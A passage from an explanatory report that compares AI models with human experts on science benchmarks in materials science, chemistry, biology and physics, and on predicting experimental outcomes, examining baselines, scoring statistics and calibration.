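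Giving the models a few solved examples also closed part of the gap. On the titanium alloy images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% without examples and 90% with eight, compared with 95% for the researchers. So it could distinguish most of the images once it was shown what each label looked like. But the effect was erratic, since two examples lowered its score to 27% and sixteen gave 75%. The examples also came from the same collection as the test images, and a scientist with a new material would not have such examples.

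Models relied on the images for much of their success. Without them, GPT-4o's reported score fell from 59% to 34%. That is still about ten percentage points above what guessing would score, so the wording of some questions must give clues to the answer.

### Newer models

The models in these MatCha results date from 2023 to 2025. Models have since become much better at reading images in general, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best human expert on MMMU. It would probably do much better on MatCha than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but newer results on specialised images are mixed.

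Models score highest on MatQnA, which covers ten characterisation techniques. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that the best models of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered nearly 90% of its 2,219 objective questions correctly. This score isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 89% on MatCha because the questions were different. GPT-4.1 also wrote the MatQnA questions from published articles, which may have made them easier for it to answer. The result shows that models can handle many routine questions about characterisation data, but not how a materials scientist would compare.

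Zhu and colleagues' specialised model, MatVerse, scored 67.2% on the 1,153 questions in MaCBench in November 2026. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher, and they give no human score. MatVerse had an unusual advantage because Zhu and colleagues trained it on images they found by searching for ones similar to those in MaCBench. It still scored only 2.2 points higher than the model it was built from.

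That small overall gain is the net result of large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. MatVerse improved by about 20 points at recognising laboratory equipment and hand-drawn molecules. Its score fell from 90% to 40% on questions about spectra, and from 59.8% to 55.3% on questions that require reasoning. It still scored only about 20% on images from atomic force microscopes, which map the height of a surface with a very fine tip.

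MatVerse also remained weak on images in MatSciBench, the set of textbook problems. Training raised its score on the text-only problems from 61% to 67%, but its score on the problems with images stayed at about 50%, even though four-fifths of its training examples contained images.

Larger models have trouble with specialised measurements as well. *CrystalXRD-Bench* (2026) tested whether seven leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could work out which layers of atoms caused the main peaks in a diffraction plot. The models received a file describing the crystal's structure, but often failed to reason correctly from it. *LabOPBench* (2026) tests laboratory decisions in organic chemistry. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored between 41% and 49% on 42 of its questions about nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for working out the structure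 of molecules.

The MATRIX results are less useful for judging the best models, because McGrath and colleagues tested only small ones. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.69 on the text tasks and 0.39 on the image tasks. People might also find the image tasks harder, but MATRIX has no human baseline to check this. OmniMatBench has one, but Liu and colleagues' overall scores combine problems with and without images.

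So the 2024 gap has probably narrowed, at least for common kinds of image, but these newer scores cannot show by how much. Measuring that would require testing current models and trained people on the same images.

### Comparing judgments without an answer key

Some characterisation tasks have no answer key, such as judging how flat the bands in a band structure are. A band structure is a diagram of the energies electrons can have in a crystal, depending on their momentum, and a flat band is a nearly horizontal line in it. If a flat band lies close to the Fermi level, roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the available states, the electrons interact strongly. This can lead to magnetism or superconductivity.

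Physicists can recognise a flat band by eye, but they have no agreed formula for flatness. A band may be very flat over a short stretch or fairly flat over a long one, and its distance from the Fermi level also varies.

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) showed 200 pairs of band structures to ten researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics. For each pair, the researchers chose the material with the flatter band or called it a tie. GPT-5.4 received the same images and question, with its reasoning switched off. It judged every pair twice, with the materials' positions swapped the second time, and its answer counted only if it picked the same material both times.

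Okabe and colleagues also calculated a simple score for each material, the width of its flattest band near the Fermi level.

| Who or what was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two experts, on average | 86.5% |
| Expert majority and the simple score | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert majority | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 and the simple score | 67% |

Agreement among experts shows how well a model could reasonably be expected to do. If two experts agree on 86.5% of pairs, it makes no sense to require a model to agree with both of them on every pair. A model that agreed with individual experts as often as they agree with each other would be about as good a substitute for one of them as another expert is, at least on this measure. A coin toss would agree with a clear choice half the time, so the useful range is between 50% and the experts' own rate.

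Agreement among experts shows whether they apply a common standard, but they can still all be wrong, for instance if they learned the same bad habit. If each expert followed the simple score but slipped at random on 20% of pairs, two experts would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. Okabe and colleagues made this calculation with the experts' actual error rates, and 44 of the 45 pairs of experts disagreed less than it predicted. Some of this happens because certain comparisons are hard for everyone. After allowing for that, the researchers still found more agreement than independent mistakes could explain.

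GPT-5.4's 80% is its agreement with the majority of ten experts, whereas the experts' 86.5% is the agreement between two individuals. A single expert would also agree with the majority more often than with another individual, because the majority view is more stable than one person's opinion. If experts made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, 86.5% agreement between two of them would mean that each matched the experts' common view about 93% of the time. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because some pairs are harder than others, but the model's shortfall against a single expert is likely to be nearer 10 points than 6.

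The 80% (138 matches in 172 comparisons) also leaves out the pairs on which GPT-5.4 changed its answer when the positions were swapped. The experts had a clear majority on at least 193 of the 200 pairs, and GPT-5.4 consistently gave the majority's answer on only about 70% of those.

By these percentages, the simple score predicted the experts' choices at least as well as GPT-5.4 did. But in the 27 comparisons where the score predicted the wrong material, GPT-5.4 made the same choice as the experts 25 times, so it captured some of what experts look for that the score leaves out. It apparently got this from the band structure diagrams, since the result was almost the same (24 out of 26) when it saw only those, without the crystal images or the names of the compounds.

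GPT-5.4 disagreed with the experts on 34 pairs, and the simple score supported the experts on 32 of them. This suggests that GPT-5.4 misread those diagrams rather than just applying a different but reasonable idea of flatness. It might have made fewer such mistakes with its reasoning switched on.

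## How do models compare with chemists, biologists and physicists?

The human baselines in these three fields come from very different people: chemists who worked alongside the test's makers, second-year undergraduates, biologists with PhDs, and secondary-school students who train for physics olympiads. Several of the newest and most realistic tests have no human scores.

### Chemistry

ChemBench, published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, has more than 2,700 questions. On average, the best models scored higher than the best chemists in the study, but the models failed some basic tasks and were overconfident about their answers.

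According to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, a post by the leader of the research group, the group's members collected and reviewed questions every day but couldn't tell whether a score of 20%, 50% or 80% would be impressive. They therefore asked colleagues in chemistry to take the test.

ChemBench gave the models each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that lists its atoms and bonds. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, and furfural is O=Cc1ccco1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close a ring. Most chemists do not find such strings intuitive, so the group built a website that drew the molecules for them.

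Giving chemists drawn molecules and models text notation is probably the fairest arrangement, since each gets a form they can handle. But it turns some questions into different tasks for the two groups. A chemist can see at a glance that a drawn molecule is symmetrical, while a model has to work that out from the order of the letters. A model may therefore fail such a question because of the notation rather than a gap in its knowledge of chemistry.

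The post's author calls the models "superhuman" on these tests and reports that many of them outscored the PhD students who took part. The author suggests that chemists should be as keen to use such models as to recruit a student with twice everyone else's marks, and that teachers should ask what an exam measures if a model can easily score well on it. The second suggestion weakens the first, because high marks in a student usually go with other abilities, such as noticing that a reaction has gone wrong, and an exam cannot show whether the same is true of a model.

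SUPERChem, a test from Peking University, gave a much closer result. Its writers took the 500 questions from unpublished exams or adapted them from research papers so that models could not simply remember the answers. Second-year chemistry majors at the university scored 40.3% on the closed-book test. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, reached 38.5% at its high reasoning setting.

On 500 questions, a score of 38.5% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 1.8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The university concludes that top models rival undergraduates but have not surpassed trained human experts. The results support only the first claim, because all 174 participants were undergraduates.

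Models beat PhD students on ChemBench but only matched second-year students on SUPERChem, even though GPT-5 came out after the ChemBench study. One likely reason is that SUPERChem's questions need several linked steps of deduction, whereas Peking University describes earlier chemistry tests as focused on basic skills. Another is that the university's chemistry majors are a highly selected group and had probably sat similar exams more recently than ChemBench's PhD students.

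The SUPERChem team also compared each model's reasoning with checkpoints in an expert solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the expert route closely. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think was similarly accurate, but its reasoning matched the expert solutions less closely. The university attributes this to shortcuts, though a model may also have found another valid route. Models most often went wrong when predicting a product's structure, explaining a reaction mechanism or relating a molecule's structure to its activity.

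Newer models still do poorly on linked questions. *ChemInsight* (2026), a test from November, groups 203 questions into 50 bundles and scores models on scope, the share of all questions answered correctly, and depth, how far a model gets through a multi-step task. A model that answers scattered questions correctly but keeps failing at an early step would score better on scope than on depth. Scores were low on both, even though eight of the models were recent reasoning models.

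The introduction to *ChemInsight* cites earlier work for the claim that models still trail human experts in chemistry, but ChemBench found the opposite. Both claims may be true, with models ahead of experts on short exam questions and behind them on long problems. Low model scores alone can't show that models trail experts on long problems. Testing that would require experienced chemists to take SUPERChem or ChemInsight.

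### Biology

In biology, test makers have moved from exam questions towards tasks that resemble daily research. LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was the first broad test of this kind. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, spotting faults in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences.

Some of its hardest questions concern cloning, in which biologists insert a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule so that cells will copy it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since passed the human score on these questions. It also repeats the original study's warning about the quality of that human score, so the models' lead is uncertain.

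The successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require open-ended answers. In the protocol tasks, a biologist changes one step of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. Given the bad result, the model has to identify the mistake. In some of the sequence tasks, the model has to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch a laboratory will copy. A program then simulates the copying to check whether the design works.

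Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Part of the drop occurs because models can no longer gain points by guessing. On four-option questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers gains 10 points on average by guessing the rest.

Much of the remaining difficulty comes from having to find information. Models read figures fairly well when they were given the image, worse when they were given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first. Web search and code helped them a lot with facts in papers, patents and clinical trials. They still did badly with specialised databases, where several entries may have similar names and the model must pick the right one.

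Laurent and colleagues report results only for models, and biologists would probably find these tasks harder too, so the drop doesn't show that people once again outperform models.

Biologists are specialists, so testing them outside their specialties underrates them. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids this by matching questions to each virologist's specialty. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the test's 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require images.

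As with GPQA's experts, a fair comparison then needs a separate model score on each virologist's own questions. Using only part of the test creates a similar problem. Beam's developers ran only the 107 questions without images, and they warn against reading the result as a score on the whole test. They add that a human reference score can come from subsets matched to individual experts rather than from the full set.

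*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with biologists on longer tasks, for which the models could use software tools. One task was to design DNA fragments that would join into a given sequence, and another was to write a program for a liquid-dispensing robot. The biologists had a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent industry experience. They had also worked with DNA in the laboratory for at least a year and written Python for at least two.

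The biologists had up to five hours per task and averaged 0.33 out of 1 on the fragments task and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model beat the median biologist on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on the robot task in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the fragments task after the researchers corrected for its refusal of more than half of the requests.

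The lead is very large, but the median biologist may have been easy to beat. Twelve people attempted the fragments, and their average score has a margin of ±0.12. If that is a standard error, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so most people must have scored close to 0 or 1. The median biologist then probably scored near 0, while a few did about as well as the best models.

Pay may have mattered too. The biologists received a flat $200 for each finished task. If they used the full five hours, that came to $40 an hour, less than half of what GPQA's experts earned.

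Some of the biologists' mistakes were in biology and others in programming. Liu and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, fixed simple errors in the code before marking it, but a biologist who had never programmed this kind of robot would still have had to learn how within the five hours. The result is good evidence that models combine the two skills better than most biologists do, but weaker evidence that they know more biology.

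OpenAI's two life-science tests from 2026 are closer to routine research. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, contains 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Just over half the tasks come with files, such as gel images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. The models could browse the web.

In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. It must sort the measured spots into four groups, identify the main type of cell in each, and recommend one or two treatments that target markers on the tumour cells. The rubric gives 10 points for identifying two of the groups as tumour and another 10 for noticing that none consists of immune cells. The two recommended drugs earn 6 points each. An answer needs at least 70% of the points to pass.

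| Model | Average share of points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in the life sciences, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links. It was strongest at explaining findings to a particular audience and at connecting laboratory results with clinical use. Producing exact outputs, such as DNA sequences and chemical structures, was among the weakest areas for every model. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but rarely or never passed, often because it missed a constraint or did not finish a calculation.

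Liu and colleagues at OpenAI report no human baseline for LifeSciBench, although a separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks and overwhelmingly agreed that they were realistic. Without a baseline, the 36.1% score is hard to interpret. The rubrics have 25 items on average, and a scientist working alone might well leave out several that a group of reviewers would want.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from 6 November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw data such as gels, plates and instrument readings. Tests based on papers may leave out the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work, because researchers choose which charts and images to include in their papers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performed better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

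### Physics

The comparison with the most questions is in physics. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,586 problems from the training materials of secondary-school students who had won first prizes in competitions. All the problems come with diagrams, and about two-thirds require a formula as the answer.

In one problem, the water in a long, shallow lake rocks from end to end, and the solver has to find how long one oscillation takes. The trick is to treat the water as a single body with a flat, slightly tilted surface. As the tilt changes, the water's centre of mass moves mostly sideways, and its energy follows the same kind of equation as that of a weight on a spring. This gives:

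- period = πL / √(3gh), where L is the length of the lake, h is its depth and g is the acceleration due to gravity

The solver then has to notice that measurements in small tanks come out about 15% longer than the formula predicts, correct for this, and apply the result to Lake Vättern in Sweden. The answer is about 3.2 hours.

The human baseline comes from other students with olympiad training. Grok-4.2 was the best of the 18 models:

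| Branch | Students | Grok-4.2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 47.6% | 34.0% | 13.6 |
| Electromagnetism | 42.3% | 26.6% | 15.7 |
| Thermodynamics | 51.7% | 35.4% | 16.3 |
| Modern physics | 54.2% | 33.0% | 21.2 |
| Optics | 57.3% | 25.4% | 31.9 |
| Reported total | 48.5% | 33.7% | 14.8 |

The totals look slightly too high. Weighting each branch's score by its number of problems gives 47.6% for the students and 31.6% for Grok-4.2, a gap of 16 points.

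A bigger problem is that 48.5% overstates a typical student's score, because two or three students attempted each problem and Xu and colleagues kept only the best result. If each student solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k students solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This equals 48.5% when p is about 28% with two students per problem, or 20% with three.

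In reality, students tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the typical student probably scored higher than that figure, though still below 48.5%. Grok-4.2's 33.7% falls within this range. Xu and colleagues averaged the model's results in Chinese and English instead of keeping the better one, so it did not have the same advantage. The model clearly trails the best of a small group of students, but it may match or outperform a typical one.

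The students also worked under varying conditions. Some of their answers were first attempts taken from their training records. They answered other problems closed-book, with a calculator and up to 45 minutes per problem. The average participant answered about 2,000 problems, which would take 1,500 hours at 45 minutes each, so many of the answers probably came from the records or took much less time.

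The models had neither calculators nor code in the main test. In a separate trial on 400 problems, access to Python raised Claude Opus 4.6's answer score by 15 points and the older GPT-4o's by 3.5. Numerical problems and equations made up more of this sample than of the full set, so the overall gain might be smaller, but it could still close much of the gap with the students. Code lowered scores on OmniMatBench, where the models had to use it even on problems that didn't need it.

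The students scored higher in optics than in any other branch of physics, while Grok-4.2 scored lowest there. Keeping the best of several attempts raises the students' scores in every branch, so it does not easily explain the difference. A more likely cause is that optics problems depend on the exact geometry of light rays, which the solver often has to read from a diagram. The automated graders were also least accurate in optics, but they graded the students' answers too.

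Other results also suggest that models have trouble setting up problems. Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers, and in about two-thirds of them the model had misread the situation or the geometry, or applied the wrong physical law. Only 6% were purely numerical errors. In one case, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and so missed one of two correct solutions. The diagrams may also have helped the models little, since o3-mini scored 26.2% from the text alone, while GPT-5.2 scored 24.0% with the diagrams.

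The students' scores fell steadily as the problems got harder, but most models did worst on problems of medium difficulty and better on the hardest ones. Xu and colleagues think this is because developers train models on official olympiad problems, and the hardest problems are more like those than ordinary practice problems are. If so, a model's score on a famous competition overstates how well it would do on less familiar physics.

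Scores on "olympiad-level" questions vary a lot. GPT-5.2 scored 24.0% on PhysElite but 77% on the olympiad-style half of FrontierScience. The FrontierScience questions cover all three fields, need no images and have a single short answer. Many PhysElite problems have several parts, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. GPT-5.2 also used its highest reasoning setting on FrontierScience, and at lower effort its score fell to 67.5%.

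FrontierScience has no human baseline, and one would be hard to obtain for its research problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that each of these problems may need specialists in its narrow area, whose answers would have to be combined into a consensus. Testers would also have to decide how long people and models may work, since more reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on these problems from 18% to 25%.

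### Comparing the three fields

In these results, models did better than people on at least some chemistry and biology tests and worse in physics, but this probably reflects differences between the tests more than between the fields. On GPQA Diamond, physics was o1's best subject by more than 20 points and chemistry was its worst. On FrontierScience, however, models did best in chemistry in both halves and worst in physics on the research problems. The ranking on the research problems is uncertain, because the public set has only 20 per field, so a field's score could have a standard error of almost ten points.

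The kind of question is a better guide than the field to how models compare with experts. Models lead most clearly when the problem is given as text and the answer depends on well-documented knowledge. This is true of the ABC-Bench tasks as well as exam questions, because the method for joining DNA and the robot's commands are both public.

On long chains of deduction, the best models tested are closer to good students. An early mistake can make every later step wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 made its first mistake at about step 2.5 of its PhysElite solutions on average. It earned 50% of the marks for individual steps but only 28% for final answers. The students earned 65% and 48.5%, so a larger share of their good working led to a correct answer.

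Models do worse when they have to take information from a diagram, a file or a database. In LifeSciBench and LABBench2, this could be because such tasks are harder for everyone, but nobody has published biologists' scores to compare. That explanation doesn't fit optics, where students found the problems easier than those in any other branch of physics.

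## Can models predict experimental results as well as experts?

Almost all the questions in the earlier sections have settled answers, which a well-read person or model may remember. But a model cannot have memorised an experimental result that came out after developers collected its training data. The result may also be impossible for anyone to predict, because it depends on details that only the experiment can reveal.

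*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and a group of experts on 405 predictions of experimental results. One task is to predict how far the output of a lithium niobate chip, which uses voltage to control light, drifts over 16 minutes. The answer is about 8 decibels. A specialist may know that such chips drift but would struggle to derive the figure for this one. Nobody knows the best possible score on such questions, so a score of 25% might be poor or close to the limit. The human baseline therefore matters more here than on an exam, where a perfect score is possible in principle.

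### The tasks and the experts

The tasks come from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, which Sehwag and colleagues treat as later than the models' training data. They cover 33 subfields: 14 in biology, 10 in chemistry and 9 in physics. For each task, a specialist described the experiment and the measurements, then wrote a question about the outcome. The models had no web access, so that they could not look up the paper.

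About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice, with three or four options. For the numerical tasks, specialists set a range of acceptable values. Gemini 3 Pro marked the free-form answers against rubrics, counting an answer as correct only if it covered every point. One rubric, for an experiment on how dopamine helps mice unlearn fear, has seven points, so a prediction that gets six right scores zero.

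A separate group of experts provided the human baseline. About three-quarters of them had doctorates, and the published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people. Each task appears to have been answered by a single expert. Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to tasks by subfield and say that people answered questions within their area of active research, but the paper's list of specialties suggests a looser match. It includes zoology under quantum and atomic physics, and digital technologies in education under polymer chemistry.

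The experts may also have had better access to information. The models could not look anything up, while at least one expert drew on specific published results. In a sample answer about collisions between gold nuclei, that expert cites the value the same detector had measured in an earlier round of experiments.

### Results by format and field

The models predicted between 14% and 26% of the outcomes correctly, and the experts about 20%. These are the results for the experts and three of the newest models:

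| | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All tasks** | **20.2%** | **25.3%** | **23.0%** | **20.6%** |
| Multiple-choice | 26.5% | 36.2% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Free-form | 22.1% | 22.4% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Numerical | 8.9% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| Biology | 23.2% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 20.7% |
| Physics | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.3% | 22.0% |
| Chemistry | 8.8% | 26.1% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

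Models and experts were again close to parity. Six of the 15 models scored higher than the experts, but none by a clear margin. Gemini 3 Pro was five points ahead, with a standard error of about three points on that gap.

The experts' 26.5% on multiple-choice questions is hardly better than guessing, which would score at least 25% on questions with one correct option. A few questions may have several correct options, which makes guessing less successful. Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly higher. But the models' scores fell when Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones. The options evidently help a model recognise an outcome it would not have come up with.

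Sehwag and colleagues call chemistry the hardest field, and it was for the experts, who got only 9 of 102 chemistry tasks right, and for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did as well in chemistry as in physics. Without chemistry, the experts would score 24% and Gemini 25%, so nearly all of Gemini's lead over them comes from chemistry. The experts may have scored low there because they were loosely matched to the questions, since those who answered chemistry questions included specialists in molecular biology and engineering physics.

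### The effect of background knowledge

Every model and expert also attempted the tasks with a short list of relevant facts, which specialists had compiled mainly from earlier studies. These facts raised the models' scores by about three points on average. The experts gained less than one point, which amounts to three more correct answers.

The models could already recall most of these facts. When Sehwag and colleagues turned the facts into questions, GPT-5.2 answered 95% correctly. Yet most models did better with the full list than with only the facts they had got wrong, so supplying facts they could already recall still helped.

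Asking the models to write their own lists usually lowered their scores. The score of o3-mini fell from 20% to 15%, although Claude Opus 4.5 gained about two points. For most of the models, then, missing knowledge is a smaller problem than picking out the facts that matter for a particular experiment.

### Why equal accuracy can be unequally useful

A prediction is more useful if it comes with a reliable indication of whether to trust it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a person or model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of their predictions made with 70% confidence come true.

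Suppose that two forecasters each predict the results of 100 experiments and get 20 right. Both mark 20 of their predictions as likely to be correct and the other 80 as doubtful:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked likely | 16 of 20 right (80%) | 4 of 20 right (20%) |
| Marked doubtful | 4 of 80 right (5%) | 16 of 80 right (20%) |
| All predictions | 20 of 100 right | 20 of 100 right |

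A laboratory that can act on only 20 predictions would get 16 correct ones from A and 4 from B. It could also skip some experiments if it used A, because the results A marks as likely are fairly reliable. B's labels are useless, even though B is just as accurate overall.

A forecaster can be calibrated in the strict sense without being useful. If B had attached a confidence of 20% to every prediction, B would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings wouldn't help anyone choose between the predictions. A is useful because A is right more often when more confident. Sehwag and colleagues use "calibration" mainly for this second property, which statisticians often call discrimination. Their confidence ratings use a scale of 1 to 5 rather than percentages, so they can't be strictly compared with accuracy.

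### How well experts and models judged their own predictions

The experts and models predicted each outcome and rated how feasible it was to predict without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. Sehwag and colleagues report that the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating the models gave.

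The detailed results for Claude Opus 4.5, without background knowledge, show how large the difference is:

| Feasibility rating | Experts, by their own ratings | Claude, by its own ratings | Claude, by the experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible) | 3.1% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 21.3% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 12.2% | Not used | 15.0% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 75.5% | 13.6% | 47.6% |

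The experts gave their top rating to 49 tasks and got 37 of them right, almost half of all their correct answers. Claude gave its top rating to about 28 tasks and got about four right. The experts could tell which outcomes were more predictable, and their ratings were a better guide to Claude's accuracy than Claude's own ratings were (last column).

The figure of about 20% accuracy at every rating is a simplification. GPT-5.2 was right on 9% of the tasks it rated 2, 23% of those it rated 4, and about a third of the nine or so it rated 5. It had some ability to tell its good predictions from its bad ones, but far less than the experts had.

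The contrast also depends on which rating one uses. Experts and models rated their confidence in each answer too, and here the experts did much less well. They were right on 12% of the answers in which they had least confidence and 30% of those in which they had most. Of the 20 answers that experts gave with very high confidence, only six were correct. GPT-5.2 did about as well as the experts on this measure:

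| | Low confidence (1 or 2) | High confidence (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% right | 29% right |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% right | 24% right |

Much of GPT-5.2's success comes from giving lower confidence ratings to numerical questions, which are hard. Its average ratings imply that about 70 of its 83 low-confidence answers were to numerical questions. The experts were also less confident about numerical questions. Other models hardly varied their confidence. Qwen 3 235B gave the top confidence rating on about three-quarters of the tasks and was right on 17% of them, a more extreme overconfidence than the ChemBench study found.

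The experts' feasibility ratings predicted their accuracy much better than their confidence ratings did. This is odd, because someone who thinks an outcome is easy to predict, and has just predicted it, should normally be confident. It is also odd that experts correctly answered only 10 of the 200 tasks they rated 1 or 2 for feasibility. Around 70 of the 200 tasks were probably multiple-choice, and guessing on these alone would have produced about 17 correct answers.

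Tempting wrong options could explain the low end, since the question writers based them on reasonable but mistaken assumptions. Both patterns would also appear if some experts had learned the real result before they rated feasibility. Sehwag and colleagues say experts gave the ratings along with their predictions, so this may not have happened, but in their sample answer the feasibility rating comes last, after a second attempt with background knowledge. A repeat of the study could settle this by collecting the ratings before anyone answers.

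If the experts looked up earlier papers, that would help to explain the top end. The expert on gold collisions rated the outcome "very feasible" to predict because a similar measurement already existed. Knowing when the literature contains a close precedent is a valuable skill, but the models had no chance to use it.

### BrainBench

An earlier study reached a much more favourable conclusion about models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract.

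The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to the model, using a measure called perplexity:

- perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each successive word or part of a word

If a model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence.

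The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and the 171 human experts, who ranged from students to faculty, averaged 63.4%. Counting only the fifth of the experts' answers with the highest self-rated expertise raised their average to just 66.2%. Every model beat the human average, including some with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a small size even by 2024 standards.

Luo and colleagues sorted each model's choices into 20 groups by confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for all the models, as it did for the human experts.

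People and models also found different abstracts difficult. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Combining predictions can help when forecasters make different mistakes, and Luo and colleagues report that teams of people and models did better on BrainBench than either did alone.

The SciPredict results suggest a smaller benefit of the same kind. If the experts had answered the tasks they rated 4 or 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had answered the rest, together they would have got about 26% right, compared with 20% for the experts alone and 23% for Claude alone.

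### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that BrainBench offers two options, so guessing scores 50%, but this can't explain the whole gap. With the correction for guessing used earlier for GPQA, an 81.4% score on BrainBench means knowing about 63% of the answers. Assuming four options, the same correction gives Gemini 3 Pro about 15% on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions and lowers the experts' score from 27% to about 2%. SciPredict's questions are therefore much harder for both models and experts, even in multiple-choice form.

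The accuracy results from BrainBench and SciPredict are more consistent than their headline findings suggest. In both studies, the best models beat experts when they could choose between stated outcomes. The models lost that lead on SciPredict when they had to describe the outcome themselves, a task BrainBench did not include.

The findings on confidence conflict partly because the studies measured it differently. Luo and colleagues used the model's probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the model to rate its own confidence. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated rating leaves out. Luo and colleagues warn that asking a model to state its judgment in words may be less reliable, and they found that versions trained for conversation scored about three points lower than the original models. Many companies do not let outsiders see the probabilities, so testers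 of the leading models often have to rely on stated confidence.

Researchers could test this explanation because SciPredict includes several models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3 70B. They could write a true and a false outcome for each task, compare the model's perplexity on the two, and check whether the difference correlates with accuracy more strongly than the model's own rating does.

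BrainBench may also reveal more about the answer than SciPredict does. Researchers know their result when they write the opening sentences of an abstract, so the background they choose may hint at it. An altered result might then fit the rest of the abstract slightly less well. SciPredict uses a newly written description of each experiment, and reviewers removed tasks whose descriptions stated the answer.

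Awkward wording in the altered sentences was not enough to give the answer away, because scores fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that differed. They also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. But a model that uses the whole abstract could still be relying on either the science or the way its authors framed it.

A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. These models cannot be following an argument in the order a reader would. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners. They can still have real predictive ability, since patterns across thousands of studies are a reasonable basis for a forecast, but success on BrainBench is weak evidence that they reason from a method to its likely result.

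Neuroscience results might also be unusually easy to predict from text. SciPredict has only 19 neuroscience tasks, too few to check this. In biology as a whole, Gemini 3 Pro was about one point ahead of the experts, far less than the 18-point lead on BrainBench.

Models have also done well in behavioural science, another field with a large literature and noisy results. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

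Achieving a high correlation is easier than predicting values within SciPredict's numerical ranges. If every forecast were twice the true value, the correlation would be perfect, but most of the forecasts would fall outside those ranges. GPT-4 could therefore be good at judging which effects are larger but poor at predicting their sizes.

Model age is the least likely explanation. SciPredict's models are mostly newer and more capable than BrainBench's, so age alone should have improved their results. A combination of harder questions and a different way of measuring confidence fits the evidence best.

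### What newer models might change

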